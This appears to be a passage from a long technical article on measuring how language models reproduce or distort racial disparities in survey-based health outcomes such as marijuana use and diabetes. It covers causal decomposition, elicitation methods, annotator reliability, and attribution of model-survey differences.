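The method can also fail when the groups barely overlap. A respondent who is very unusual for their group gets a very large weight, and a few such people can dominate the estimate. Okanović and colleagues found an extreme case in stories generated by Gemma 4 31B, where the average error for one set of disparities was 1,076 percentage points, although a true difference between two rates cannot exceed 100. They traced the error to an unstable estimate for the NSDUH data, where the groups overlapped little.

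### Whether race can be a cause

All of this assumes that it makes sense to ask what would happen if a person's race were different. Many statisticians doubt that it does. Paul Holland and Donald Rubin coined the slogan "no causation without manipulation", which Holland defended in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). On this view, a drug can be a cause because an experimenter can give it to some people and withhold it from others. An experimenter can't assign race, so a phrase like "the effect of race on diabetes" has no clear meaning.

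The philosopher Clark Glymour and others have replied that practical limits on experiments are no reason to deny that something is a cause. For example, the moon causes tides even though nobody can move it.

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise a deeper objection, in principle, to *modularity*, the assumption that one can change a single arrow in a diagram and leave the others intact. The direct effect depends on this assumption because the analyst changes race while holding income fixed.

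Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is religion. Attending Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility are part of what Catholicism is, as hydrogen and oxygen are part of water, but a diagram could show them as effects of being Catholic. If all Catholics gave up Mass and attended a synagogue on Saturdays, the diagram would still treat "Catholic" as the same variable with the same other effects. They find this absurd and argue that sex and race work similarly. If unequal incomes and segregated housing help make race what it is in the United States, then a comparison that removes them no longer isolates the effect of race.

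They accept that individuals vary. A Catholic may skip Mass, and many Black adults have high incomes. The disagreement is over whether comparing such individuals reveals separate causes that operate in society as a whole.

Some researchers respond by breaking race into parts that can vary. In *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), Maya Sen and Omar Wasow treat race as a collection of elements such as skin color, names, dialect and neighborhood. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* gives examples of similar studies, including one in which researchers randomly assign a race to fictitious patients and see whether clinicians diagnose them differently. Such experiments are well suited to detecting discrimination by an employer or a doctor, but they are less useful for explaining survey data on marijuana, because a respondent's drug use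 isn't a decision someone else makes after learning their race.

The reply best suited to health surveys is to imagine changing something other than race. VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *Rejoinder*, defend a causal reading of race in regression analyses that doesn't require changing race. For example, a researcher can ask how much of a disparity would remain if the groups had the same income distribution. In the worked example, cutting the share of the minority group with low incomes from 50% to 30% would lower the group's rate of marijuana use by 0.8 points and change the gap from −0.2 to −1.0. The answer depends on whether income affects marijuana use, but it doesn't require race to be a cause of anything.

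This answers Holland's objection but only part of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's. A program that raised the incomes of a few thousand people would probably not change what race means. Equalizing incomes across the whole country might change it, and the other differences between the groups could then change too. The approach is therefore easier to defend for small interventions than for large ones.

The problem of manipulation does not arise for the language model. When race is a word in the prompt, a tester can replace "White" with "Black", leave the age and income unchanged, and generate new stories. This is an experiment on the model, whether or not race can be manipulated in people. The model's direct effect can therefore have a clearer causal meaning than the corresponding survey figure.

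### Reading the effects as adjusted differences

Someone who rejects the causal reading can still use the numbers. The formula contains only observed rates, so the three parts remain a well-defined way to divide a gap, much like the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition that economists use for differences in pay. Without the causal reading, the direct part is the difference between the groups among people with the same recorded characteristics. The indirect part reflects the groups' different mediators at the same ages, and the spurious part reflects their different mix of ages and sexes.

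On this reading, an omitted variable no longer makes the direct figure wrong. The −3.8 points are the difference that remains after adjusting for age, sex, education and income, whether or not state laws explain some of it. The comparison with a language model is also still valid, because the analyst applies the same formula to the survey and to the stories. If the adjusted difference is −3.8 points in the survey and 4.3 in the stories, the association between race and marijuana use in the model differs from that in the survey.

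The analyst gives up any claim about why the difference exists or what would change it. An adjusted difference in diabetes can't show how many cases a rise in incomes would prevent, or separate the effects of discrimination from those of diet. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would still urge caution, because they see the same mistake in much everyday talk of "adjusting for" characteristics that go with race. Adjusting for income compares Black and Hispanic adults with White adults on similar incomes, but the groups may have reached those incomes in very different ways, so the result isn't a purer measure of race.

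## Drawing out the disparities a language model implies

To calculate direct, indirect and spurious effects for a language model, a tester must first turn the model's text into data like the survey's. This is called elicitation, and there are several ways to do it.

### From a survey row to a story

Plečko's method starts with one survey respondent. A program copies the respondent's race, sex and age into a prompt as known facts, then lists the unknown facts with the values the model may choose for each. For marijuana, the unknown facts are education (six levels), income (seven brackets) and use last month (yes or no). The prompt also includes the population and year, and an instruction to write one story of under 200 words that mentions every fact exactly once.

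Plečko has the model write the story at temperature 1. He also sets *top-p*, which can discard unlikely tokens, to 1 so that it discards none. In one of his examples, the known facts describe a White woman aged 30 to 34, and the model writes about Sarah, who has at least a bachelor's degree, earns $50,000 to $74,999 and used marijuana in the last month.

The annotator, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, then answers a separate multiple-choice question about each unknown fact. For education, the options are the six levels, labelled A to F, and the program records the letter to which the annotator gives the highest probability. This step is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the model under test. The program adds a row to the new dataset with Sarah's race, sex and age from the survey and her education, income and marijuana use from the story, then moves on to the next respondent.

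Story prompts resemble ordinary chatbot requests more than quiz questions do, but few users would list the income brackets a character can have. The prompt also requires the model to specify whether each character uses marijuana. Ordinary fiction would rarely mention this, so the method can't show how often a model would bring up drug use unprompted.

### The three datasets

Plečko repeats the procedure three times for each survey, moving facts from the known list to the unknown list.

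| Dataset | Facts from the survey | Facts from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | race, age, sex, education, income | marijuana use |
| Mediators and outcome | race, age, sex | education, income, marijuana use |
| Everything | none | all six |

With S for the survey and M for the model, the three datasets follow these distributions:

$$P_S(x,z)\,P_S(w \mid x,z)\,P_M(y \mid x,z,w)$$

$$P_S(x,z)\,P_M(w \mid x,z)\,P_M(y \mid x,z,w)$$

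$$P_M(x,z)\,P_M(w \mid x,z)\,P_M(y \mid x,z,w)$$

Each line replaces one more S with an M, so a change in an effect from one dataset to the next comes from the part just switched to the model. In the earlier worked example, low income added 4 points to marijuana use, and 30% of the majority and 50% of the minority had low incomes. Suppose a model links income to marijuana use correctly but gives 70% of minority characters low incomes. The first dataset would match the survey. In the second, the indirect effect would double from 0.8 to 1.6 points, which would indicate that the error is in the model's rule for income.

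The order of replacement is partly a matter of convenience. A tester can easily give a model a real person's income and ask for the outcome. To start with invented people and keep the real world's rule for marijuana use, the tester would have to estimate that rule from the survey for every kind of person the model might invent.

In the third dataset, all 8,192 prompts are identical because they contain no known facts, so every difference between the characters comes from random selection. If a model keeps writing about nearly the same person, or rarely writes about minority characters, the comparison between groups will use little data.

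### Checking the annotator

To check the annotator, Plečko drew 140 story-variable pairs, such as one story and its character's income, with 14 from each of ten models. A human reader recorded the value for each pair, or marked it inconclusive if the story didn't settle it. The reader marked 4.9% of pairs inconclusive, and the annotator's values matched the reader's on 96.4% of the rest.

This shows that the annotator usually reads stories correctly, but not that it reads them equally well for each group. If 20% of characters in both groups use marijuana, and the annotator wrongly records use for 1% of White non-users and 5% of minority non-users, the recorded rates would be 20.8% and 24%. That 3.2-point disparity would come entirely from the annotator, and it is not much smaller than the 4.3-point direct effect for Gemma. Equal error rates do less harm, since misreading 3.6% of both users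 and non-users in each group would shrink every difference by about 7%.

The sample was too small to detect such a problem. All 140 pairs came from marijuana stories in which the model generated everything, so the check included no stories about diabetes. The 96.4% is also an average over six variables, and sex is probably easier to read from a story than drug use. If the pairs were spread evenly across the variables, only about 23 were about marijuana use. Reliably detecting a difference between a 1% error rate in one group and a 5% rate in another would take about 280 stories about non-users from each group.

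The annotator's question in Plečko's example also has no option for a story that doesn't mention marijuana use. The annotator has to guess a value for such a story, so if a model omits marijuana use more often for one group, those guesses affect the measured disparity. The annotator, Llama 3.3 70B, is one of the ten models under test, so it may be biased in the same direction when it reads its own stories as when it writes them. A tester could easily check for this by changing only the word for race in a finished story and seeing whether the annotator's answer changes.

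### Other ways to ask

Multiple-choice questions need no annotator, because the probability of each answer can be read directly from the model. Models tend to favor certain answer positions, so Plečko and colleagues averaged the probabilities over every order of the answers, or over 120 random orders when there were more than 120. They then rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1, which can hide how little probability the model gave to the listed answers. In the earlier example of the 16-year-old, "yes" and "no" together had a probability of only 0.04. The other 96% lay on tokens that are neither answer, such as the start of a refusal. Testers should report how much probability falls outside the listed answers.

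Asking for a percentage avoids this rescaling, but the answer options can be too coarse. Plečko and colleagues offered 22 options, consisting of 0%, 100% and 20 five-point brackets between them. The 2023 rates of marijuana use for White and Black adults, 17.1% and 19.6%, fall in the same bracket, so even a fully accurate model would show no difference. Hispanic adults, at 13.3%, fall in the next bracket down, and using the midpoints would turn their 3.8-point difference from White adults into 5 points. Asking for an exact number would solve this. To calculate a direct effect, though, the tester would need a percentage for every combination of characteristics. Six education levels, seven income brackets, two sexes and two racial groups make 168 combinations for each age group.

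*Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (Bynum and Cho, 2024) takes a different approach. The tester draws a causal diagram and writes a sentence with several possible endings for each variable. For marijuana, the program would first give the model a person's race, sex and age and pick one of six endings about education. It would then pick an income, and finally whether the person uses marijuana. At each step, the program calculates the model's probability for each permitted ending, rescales the probabilities to sum to one, and picks an ending at random according to them. The prompt contains only the text of the variables that have arrows into the current one.

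Sampling in causal order gives the tester more control than a story does. In a story, the model can mention marijuana before income, and the drug use can then influence the job it gives the person. Sampling income first prevents this. The tester can also return to one generated person, change the race, keep the education and income, and draw the outcome again. However, the data follow the tester's diagram even if it is absurd, as Bynum and Cho show with a diagram in which going to the gym affects the weather.

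The wording of the sentences was also a problem for them, because small changes can alter a model's answers. In an example about breast cancer, they wrote ten phrasings for each of 14 variables and used 50 random combinations. They then estimated how a higher level of PD-L1, a protein in the tumor, affects the choice of one treatment. The average effect was about zero with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, but with Llama 3 8B, higher PD-L1 always made the treatment more likely. They suggest using the method to look for discrimination but did not test for it.

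### How closely the rates match surveys

Plečko and colleagues compared multiple-choice answers with stated percentages on 169 tasks from ten US datasets. In the 75 low-dimensional tasks, the model gives an outcome, such as diabetes, for people described by one characteristic, such as age. In the 94 high-dimensional tasks, it gives a yes-or-no outcome for people described by two to five characteristics, such as age, sex, race and income.

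For each task, they measured the distance D between the model's probabilities and the survey's, averaged over groups according to their size. They compared it with the distance for an uninformed answer:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \max\left(1 - \frac{D_{\text{model}}}{D_{\text{uninformed}}},\; 0\right)$$

For a yes-or-no outcome, the uninformed answer is 0%, 50% or 100% for everyone, whichever is closest to the truth. If 16% of every group has a disease, the uninformed answer is 0%, which is wrong by 16 points. A model that answers 20% is wrong by 4 points and scores 75, while one that answers 32% is also wrong by 16 points and scores 0.

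On average, the best open models scored lower on the high-dimensional tasks than on the low-dimensional ones:

| | Low-dimensional | High-dimensional |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 22 | 17 |
| Stated percentage | 41 | 33 |

These open models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, date from 2023 to early 2025. Plečko and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025, on 63 of the high-dimensional tasks. Both did better than the open models when stating percentages.

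None of the models did well against a baseline that gives every group the survey's overall average. That baseline scored 46 on those 63 tasks. If the scale were reset so that the baseline scored zero, every model would score close to zero. The baseline has the advantage of using the correct average from the survey, but it contains no disparities.

A high score therefore doesn't mean that a model has the disparities right. Take two equally large groups with rates of 17% and 13%:

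| | Group A | Group B | Score | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 17% | 13% | | 4 points |
| Model 1 | 15% | 15% | 87 | 0 points |
| Model 2 | 25% | 21% | 47 | 4 points |

Model 1 scores better but misses the disparity, which Model 2 reproduces exactly. The benchmark is good evidence that these models were poor sources of health rates, but a tester interested in disparities has to calculate them separately.

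The researchers let GPT-4.1 search the web on 11 tasks where it had scored zero, eight of them about marijuana. It scored zero on all 11 again, and they could not explain why. However, a zero doesn't always mean a large error. If the true rates are all near 50%, the uninformed answer is almost right, so a model that is wrong by only a few points can score zero.

The researchers also tried *fine-tuning*, training an existing model further on new text. Gemma 3 27B wrote 2,500 stories about real respondents from each of two surveys, NSDUH and BRFSS, and the researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on them. On drug use, stated percentages improved on six of ten low-dimensional tasks for Llama and three of ten for Mistral. Both models scored zero on all 33 high-dimensional tasks before and after fine-tuning. The results for BRFSS were mixed, and some scores fell sharply.

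The test used only 2,500 stories, so a group that makes up an eighth of the respondents would appear in about 312 of them. Even a perfect learner could use those 312 to estimate a rate near 16% only to within about four percentage points. A few thousand stories about individuals were not enough to teach these two models the rates, but a much larger set might be.

### Rates a model can state but not sample

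The benchmark's scores describe models from 2025 and earlier, but the gap between its two question formats also appears in other research. In 2024, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked models how groups such as Democrats, women or Black Americans would answer opinion questions. They measured errors by *total variation*, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, this is simply the difference between the two rates, so 0.05 means five percentage points. These are the average errors for GPT-4:

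| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of the answer letters | 0.550 |
| A list of 30 simulated answers | 0.278 |
| Stated percentages | 0.229 |
| Equal probability for every answer (no model) | 0.363 |

The letter probabilities were worse than no knowledge at all, because GPT-4 put nearly all the probability on one or two answers. Across five models, the lists had 9% to 44% more error than the stated percentages, a difference Meister and colleagues call the *knowledge-to-simulation gap*. Some of that extra error is unavoidable, because even 30 answers drawn from the true distribution would have an average error of 0.115.

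In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (July 2026), Jang, Kim and Lee told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to choose A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. It chose A in all 200 separate requests, though it could state the split correctly. That comparison is a little unfair, because the split was in the prompt and the model only had to repeat it. Their test with Pew Research Center surveys is more convincing, because the prompts didn't contain the answers. The average error was 0.46 when GPT-4o played 100 people with different backgrounds, compared with 0.22 when it stated the distribution directly.

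Raising the temperature can't repair this. If the model's internal scores for two answers differ by g, then at temperature T the ratio of their probabilities is

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{g/T}$$

Jang and colleagues measured gaps above 14 on some tests. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

Jang and colleagues trace much of the problem to *instruction tuning*, the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In all three model families they compared, the tuned version sampled less accurately than the original. Plečko and colleagues, however, found that tuned models matched or beat the originals on their high-dimensional tasks. The two findings are compatible because Jang and colleagues put the target distribution in the prompt and tested only the sampling, whereas the benchmark also requires a model to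 interpret the question and to have learned the rate, and instruction tuning may help with that.

Overconfident sampling can change a disparity's label. At temperature 0.5, the odds of a one-word answer are the square of its odds at temperature 1, which has these effects:

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less common outcome, temperature 1 | 17% | 13% | 4 points |
| The same, temperature 0.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 1.8 points |
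| Common outcome, temperature 1 | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| The same, temperature 0.5 | 59.9% | 40.1% | 19.8 points |

If the survey's rates matched the model's at temperature 1, a tester using a temperature of 0.5 would report that the model dampens the disparity in the less common outcome and amplifies the disparity in the common one. Instruction tuning can sharpen a model's probabilities in a similar way even at temperature 1.

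Jang and colleagues cut the error on the Pew questions from 0.46 to 0.36, with the same number of requests, by randomly varying the order of the answers, the phrasing of the question and the place of the personal description in the prompt. Changing only spaces and punctuation had almost no effect on accuracy. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans had the same sign as the real gap on 16 of 25 questions with the fixed prompt and on 19 with varied prompts. The three-question difference could be chance, but it suggests that some apparent reversals come from using a single prompt.

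Newer models have the same weakness to differing degrees. When asked to sample from a 70/30 split, GPT-5.4 had an error of 0.13. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer every time, which is an error of 0.30. Both reproduced the split exactly when they wrote a list of 20 draws. These tests used artificial targets, so they don't measure how accurate the models are about health rates.

*BehaviorBench* (2026) confirms that most general-purpose models are more accurate when they state a distribution than when they are sampled, but finds that models trained on human behavior tend to be better at sampling. One such model, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when stating percentages. Training can also narrow the gap between the two methods. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small model to simulate a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and it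 gave heads a probability of 67.8%. They then rewarded the model for outcomes it produced too rarely and penalized it for those it produced too often, which lowered the figure to 4.1%. The best method without training removed only 19% of the error in their tests.

It isn't clear how much of this carries over to Plečko's stories. A story contains many random choices before it reaches marijuana use, and an early one, such as the character's job, may change the answer. A tester can find out by generating 50 stories from the same survey row and counting how often the answer changes.

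An audit should use the form of output that people will rely on. Someone who asks a chatbot for their risk of diabetes gets a stated percentage, while someone who asks for a thousand fictional patients gets samples. Stated percentages aren't the model's "real" distribution, even if they are closer to the survey.

### What an auditor should fix and report

An auditor should publish the full prompt, including the permitted values and their order. The prompt should name the country, year and age range, because otherwise it is unclear which population the auditor means. The example questions from Plečko and colleagues name neither a country nor a year, which may have lowered some scores. An auditor would also be wise to divide the stories among several wordings, to check whether the sign of an effect depends on the phrasing. Eight wordings with 1,024 stories each require no more stories than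 one wording with 8,192.

The report should give the exact model version, the temperature and any setting that discards unlikely tokens. It should also count refusals and omissions separately for each group. Suppose a model refuses 10% of prompts about minority characters and none about White characters, and 16% of the minority characters it does write about use marijuana. Depending on what the missing stories would have contained, the minority rate could be anywhere from 14.4% to 24.4%, a range wider than most of the disparities at issue.

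An audit's results depend on both the number of stories and the number per request. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), models came closer to a target distribution when they listed many values in one response. With separate requests, 10 of 11 models failed on every distribution, and larger samples only made the failures easier to detect. But *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that models often list the wrong number of values and that the first values in a list are biased. Values in a list also depend on one another, so the usual margins of error don't apply. Separate requests are still the better choice for an audit of stories, because they resemble separate users.

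Finally, the auditor should repeat the main comparison with a second elicitation method. For the outcome-only dataset, the auditor could ask the model for an exact percentage for each combination of characteristics and average the answers with the survey's weights. If the stories and the percentages both reverse the survey's direct effect, the reversal probably doesn't depend on the story format. If only the stories reverse it, the model can state the right direction but doesn't follow it when writing stories, and the auditor should limit the finding to stories.

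## Finding where the model departs from the survey: marijuana use and diabetes

Calculating the direct, indirect and spurious effects in the survey and in each of the three generated datasets shows which replacement moves a model's disparity away from the survey's.

### How the changes add up

Write $\text{DE}_{\text{survey}}$ for the direct effect in the survey. Write $\text{DE}_{Y}$ for its value when the model supplies only the outcome, $\text{DE}_{WY}$ when it also supplies the mediators, and $\text{DE}_{\text{all}}$ when it supplies everything. Then

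$$\text{DE}_{\text{all}} - \text{DE}_{\text{survey}} = (\text{DE}_{Y} - \text{DE}_{\text{survey}}) + (\text{DE}_{WY} - \text{DE}_{Y}) + (\text{DE}_{\text{all}} - \text{DE}_{WY})$$

The middle values cancel, so the three changes always add up to the difference between the model's direct effect and the survey's. The same is true of the indirect and spurious effects. Because the three effects add up to the plain disparity, Plečko can divide the difference between the model's disparity and the survey's into nine parts, one for each combination of pathway and replacement.

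An ordinary predictor supplies only the outcome, so six of the nine changes are zero. $\text{DE}_{Y}$, $\text{DE}_{WY}$ and $\text{DE}_{\text{all}}$ are equal, and only the change from replacing the outcome mechanism can be nonzero.

The identity would hold for any four numbers, so the fact that the changes add up with nothing left over doesn't show that each one comes from the mechanism it is credited to.

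### Gemma 3 27B on marijuana use

The table's columns give the part that Gemma supplied, and the effects are in percentage points with 95% margins. The 3.7 is the survey's 1.8 plus Plečko's reported change of 1.9 points.

| | Survey | Outcome only | Mediators and outcome | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −3.8 ± 1.8 | −1.8 ± 2.7 | 4.3 ± 2.9 | −1.0 ± 8.3 |
| Indirect | 0.2 ± 0.7 | −1.1 ± 1.2 | −0.4 ± 1.8 | 1.0 ± 4.9 |
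| Spurious | 1.8 ± 1.0 | 3.7 | 6.7 ± 3.2 | 5.8 ± 8.9 |
| Total | −1.8 | 0.8 | 10.6 | 5.8 |

Gemma dampens the direct effect when it supplies only the outcome, reverses the effect when it also supplies education and income, and dampens the effect again when it supplies everything. Labels such as "dampened" or "reversed" therefore mean little unless the tester says which dataset they describe.

Of Gemma's three direct effects, only the 4.3 is distinguishable from zero. The final effect of −1.0 could lie anywhere from −9.3 to 7.3, a range compatible with all three labels. The last replacement lowered the direct effect by 5.3 points, but the margin of error is 8.8, so there is no good evidence that the reversal disappears when Gemma generates whole people.

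The reversal is a shift of 8.1 points from the survey. Replacing the outcome mechanism contributed 2.0 ± 3.3 points, and replacing the mediator mechanism contributed 6.1 ± 4.0. Plečko attributes the reversal to the two mechanisms together, which is reasonable because the estimates are too uncertain to show which contributed more. Both depend on the same uncertain value of −1.8, and the difference between them is 4.1 points with a margin of about 6.4, if the errors in the datasets are independent.

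It may seem odd that education and income can change an effect that bypasses them. They can because the direct effect is an average, weighted by the characteristics of the White characters. Here is an invented example with two income levels:

| | Middle income | High income | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority rate minus White rate, in the model | +8 | −6 | |
| White adults in the survey | 30% | 70% | −1.8 |
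| White characters in the model's stories | 75% | 25% | +4.5 |

The direct effect changes sign even though the model's rates at each income stay the same. If something similar happened with Gemma, its minority characters would use marijuana more than White characters at some levels of education and income and less at others. Plečko's summary that Gemma "thinks" minorities use more marijuana would then be true only on average. A table of the differences by education and income would show whether this happened.

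Some of the 6.1 points may come from the change in prompt between the two datasets rather than from the education and income that Gemma assigns. When Gemma supplies only the outcome, the prompt states the person's education and income. When it supplies the mediators too, it writes all three facts into one story and may mention the marijuana first. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) examines this kind of problem in simulated surveys, where conditional probabilities obtained separately may not fit any single joint distribution and the order in which a model fills in the answers can affect the result.

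A tester could check this by copying the education and income from Gemma's stories into new prompts as known facts and asking only for marijuana use. If the direct effect stayed near 4.3, that would point to the characters' education and income as the cause, whereas a fall back towards −1.8 would point to the prompt.

The spurious effect rose from 1.8 to 6.7 points when Gemma supplied the mediators and the outcome. The characters' race, age and sex still came from the survey, so the rise can't be due to Gemma making minority characters younger than real respondents. Gemma must link age or sex to marijuana use more strongly than the survey does, either directly or through education and income. The overall rise of 4.9 points is larger than its margin of error of about 3.4, but the two changes that make it up are each smaller than theirs (1.9 ± 3.2 for the outcome mechanism and 2.9 ± 4.4 for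 the mediators). The evidence that Gemma amplified the effect is therefore stronger than the evidence for which change was responsible.

From the totals alone, a tester would see that minority characters used marijuana 10.6 points more often than White characters, while minority respondents in the survey used it 1.8 points less often than White respondents. The tester would not see that most of the 10.6 points is spurious. If a developer corrected only the direct effect, returning it to −3.8, the stories would still have a disparity of 2.5 points in the wrong direction.

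### Qwen 3.5 27B on diabetes

Plečko's other detailed case is Qwen 3.5 27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which he tested on diabetes.

| | Survey | Outcome only | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5.7 ± 2.0 | 0.2 ± 2.1 | −1.8 ± 1.6 |
| Indirect | 2.7 ± 1.3 | 3.2 ± 1.3 | −6.3 ± 1.5 |
| Spurious | −5.2 ± 1.3 | −1.8 ± 1.3 | −1.6 ± 3.3 |
| Total | 3.2 | 1.6 | −9.7 |

The outcome mechanism accounts for most of the change in the direct effect. Given real people's age, sex, education, income, body mass index and exercise, Qwen produced nearly the same rate of diabetes for both racial groups on average, without the 5.7-point difference found in the survey. The other two replacements together lowered the direct effect by a further 2.0 points, which is within the margin of error.

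The indirect effect, by contrast, barely moved when Qwen supplied only the outcome, so Qwen's rule for diabetes turns the groups' real differences in weight, exercise, education and income into about the right disparity. The indirect effect fell to −0.1 ± 1.8 when Qwen generated those characteristics itself, and to −6.3 when it generated everything. A negative value means that, by Qwen's own rule for diabetes, the minority characters had healthier profiles than White characters of the same age and sex. They might weigh less, for example, or exercise more.

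Plečko attributes the largest fall, 6.2 ± 2.4 points, to the mechanism for race and background. In his formula, that mechanism can alter the indirect effect only by changing the ages and sexes of the White characters over which the analyst averages. This could explain the fall only if the indirect effect in Qwen's stories varied by at least 6.2 points between people of different ages or sexes. If it varies less than that, Qwen must assign weight and exercise differently when it also generates the character's race and age, which would again be an effect of the prompt.

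The tester can tell these explanations apart without new stories by taking the dataset in which race, age and sex came from the survey, reweighting it to match the ages and sexes of the White characters Qwen invented, and recalculating the indirect effect. If the effect stays near zero, the ages and sexes are not the reason.

The spurious effect shrank from −5.2 to −1.8 when Qwen supplied the outcome, returned to −4.8 ± 2.4 when it also supplied the mediators, and ended at −1.6. The outcome mechanism's change of 3.4 points is almost equal to the overall change of 3.6, because the other two changes nearly cancel. Qwen's rule for diabetes understates the advantage the minority group gets from being younger, but the mediators it generates happen to make up the difference. A tester who looked only at the −4.8 would wrongly conclude that Qwen reproduces that advantage.

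Errors can also offset each other in the total disparity. When only the outcome was replaced, nearly all of the direct effect and about two thirds of the spurious effect disappeared. Because the two effects have opposite signs, the total showed only moderate dampening, from 3.2 points to 1.6. In the fully generated stories, the total was −9.7 points, but only 1.8 of those points were direct, so most of the gap does not come from Qwen treating being White as a risk factor for diabetes in its own right. A developer trying to fix the disparity should look first at the characters' weight, exercise, education and income.

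### The order of replacement

Plečko's order of replacement is one of several, and other orders can attribute the same difference to different mechanisms. To illustrate, suppose that in the invented example with two income levels, the survey's minority rate is 3.8 points below the White rate at both incomes.

| Order | Credited to the outcome | Credited to the mediators |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome first | +2.0 | +6.3 |
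| Mediators first | +8.3 | 0 |

If the model's incomes are substituted first, the difference doesn't change, because the survey's difference is the same at every income. The outcome mechanism then accounts for the whole 8.3-point change. Both orders go from −3.8 to +4.5, and their steps add up exactly. These numbers are close to Gemma's, so the finding that substituting its mediators was the step that reversed the direct effect could depend entirely on the order. The reversal itself doesn't depend on the order, because the dataset with both Gemma's mediators and its outcome is the same either way.

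*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) describes the same problem in banking, where analysts explain why this year's forecast of loan losses differs from last year's by swapping in the new inputs one at a time. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) warn in *Why did the distribution change?* that replacing causal mechanisms one after another can make the attribution arbitrary. Their remedy is the *Shapley value*, from game theory, which averages each mechanism's contribution over all possible orders. In the example, this would attribute 5.15 points to the outcome and 3.15 to the mediators.

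Averaging removes the dependence on order, but splitting a joint effect evenly is still a convention. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) compares such an effect to instant coffee, which requires both powder and water. Adding them one at a time gives all the credit to whichever went in last. One can instead report the joint part separately. In the example, the outcome mechanism alone contributes 2.0 points, the mediators alone contribute nothing, and the combination contributes 6.3. This description seems the most informative because it shows that neither mechanism alone would have reversed the effect.

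Three mechanisms can go in six orders. Covering all six requires eight datasets, and Plečko has four of them. The other four require rules estimated from the survey, but one would be fairly easy to make. The analyst could fit a model of marijuana use to the survey and apply it to the people Gemma has already generated. That dataset would be enough to compare the two orders in the table.

In *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) developed an estimator for such mixed datasets that can be combined with Shapley values. The obstacle is overlap, because the estimator still requires the survey to contain people like the characters Gemma generates. If many of those characters have a combination of age, education and income that is rare among respondents, a fitted model would have to extrapolate, and reweighting would rely on very few people.

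The choice of comparison group can matter as much as the order. In the invented example, weighting the model's differences by White adults' incomes gives −1.8. If half of minority adults had middle incomes and half had high incomes, weighting by their incomes would give +1.0, and the tester would report a reversal before replacing any mediators. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* that switching the reference group can change the substantive conclusion of an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, in both real and simulated data. A tester can calculate the effects both ways from the same stories.

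### Why the margins widen when the model chooses race

When Gemma also generated race, age and sex, the margin on its direct effect grew from 2.9 to 8.3 points, and the margin on its spurious effect from 3.2 to 8.9 points. Qwen's margins hardly changed. The number of stories was the same, so the most likely explanation is that Gemma wrote about few minority characters, or about minority and White characters who had little in common.

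Models vary widely in the racial mix they produce. In one experiment in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, the prompt set a target of 32.6% Black or Hispanic people, but Llama 3.3 produced 1.9% and Qwen3 52.7%. Among 8,192 stories, those shares would give about 156 and 4,317 Black or Hispanic characters. For a marijuana rate near 16%, the margin of error would be 5.8 percentage points with the smaller group and 1.1 with the larger, before any adjustment for age or income.

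A similar pattern appears when the prompt gives no target. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compares workers invented by language models in 41 occupations with US labor statistics. Gemini came close to the real racial variety within occupations, but GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral produced much less. Their average entropy, which is higher when a population is more mixed, was between 0.62 and 0.83, compared with 1.31 in the statistics.

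Generating more stories would reduce the margin of error, but slowly. Cutting Gemma's from 8.3 points to 2.9 would take about eight times as many stories, or roughly 67,000. In extreme cases, more stories might not help at all. Okanović and colleagues had to exclude comparisons in which only one racial group remained after they removed unusable stories, and in one of their marijuana runs the estimator failed because every story had the same outcome. An audit should therefore report how many characters of each group the model generated, since a very skewed mix is itself a departure from the survey.

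### What two selected cases can support

Plečko calculated 270 effects (nine for each combination of ten models and three surveys) and chose two models to describe in detail. Both have striking reversals, and Qwen 3.5 27B has the highest share of reversals of the ten. They show what the method can find, but they aren't typical.

Picking the most striking of many results also makes chance findings more likely. If all 270 model effects were really zero, about seven would still appear to be statistically significant reversals. The three reversals above hold up differently against this standard:

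| Reversal | Estimate | Expected number this strong by chance, out of 270 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, marijuana, direct | 4.3 ± 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen, diabetes, direct | −1.8 ± 1.6 | 4 |
| Qwen, diabetes, indirect | −6.3 ± 1.5 | almost none |

The evidence for Qwen's indirect reversal is therefore strong, and the evidence for Gemma's is fairly convincing, but Qwen's direct reversal could easily be due to chance. Qwen's direct effect still differs from the survey's by 7.5 points, with a margin of about 2.6, so it is safer to say that Qwen lacks the survey's direct effect than that it reverses it.

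Newer models from the same families also fail to match the survey's effects. In October 2026, Okanović and colleagues had Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B generate everything from a plain prompt. For the final outcomes, such as marijuana use, diabetes and salary, the average error in the direct effect was 6.0 points for Gemma and 6.5 for Qwen. These figures average the sizes of the errors over three surveys and a synthetic population, so they don't show whether either model still reverses the effects its predecessor reversed.

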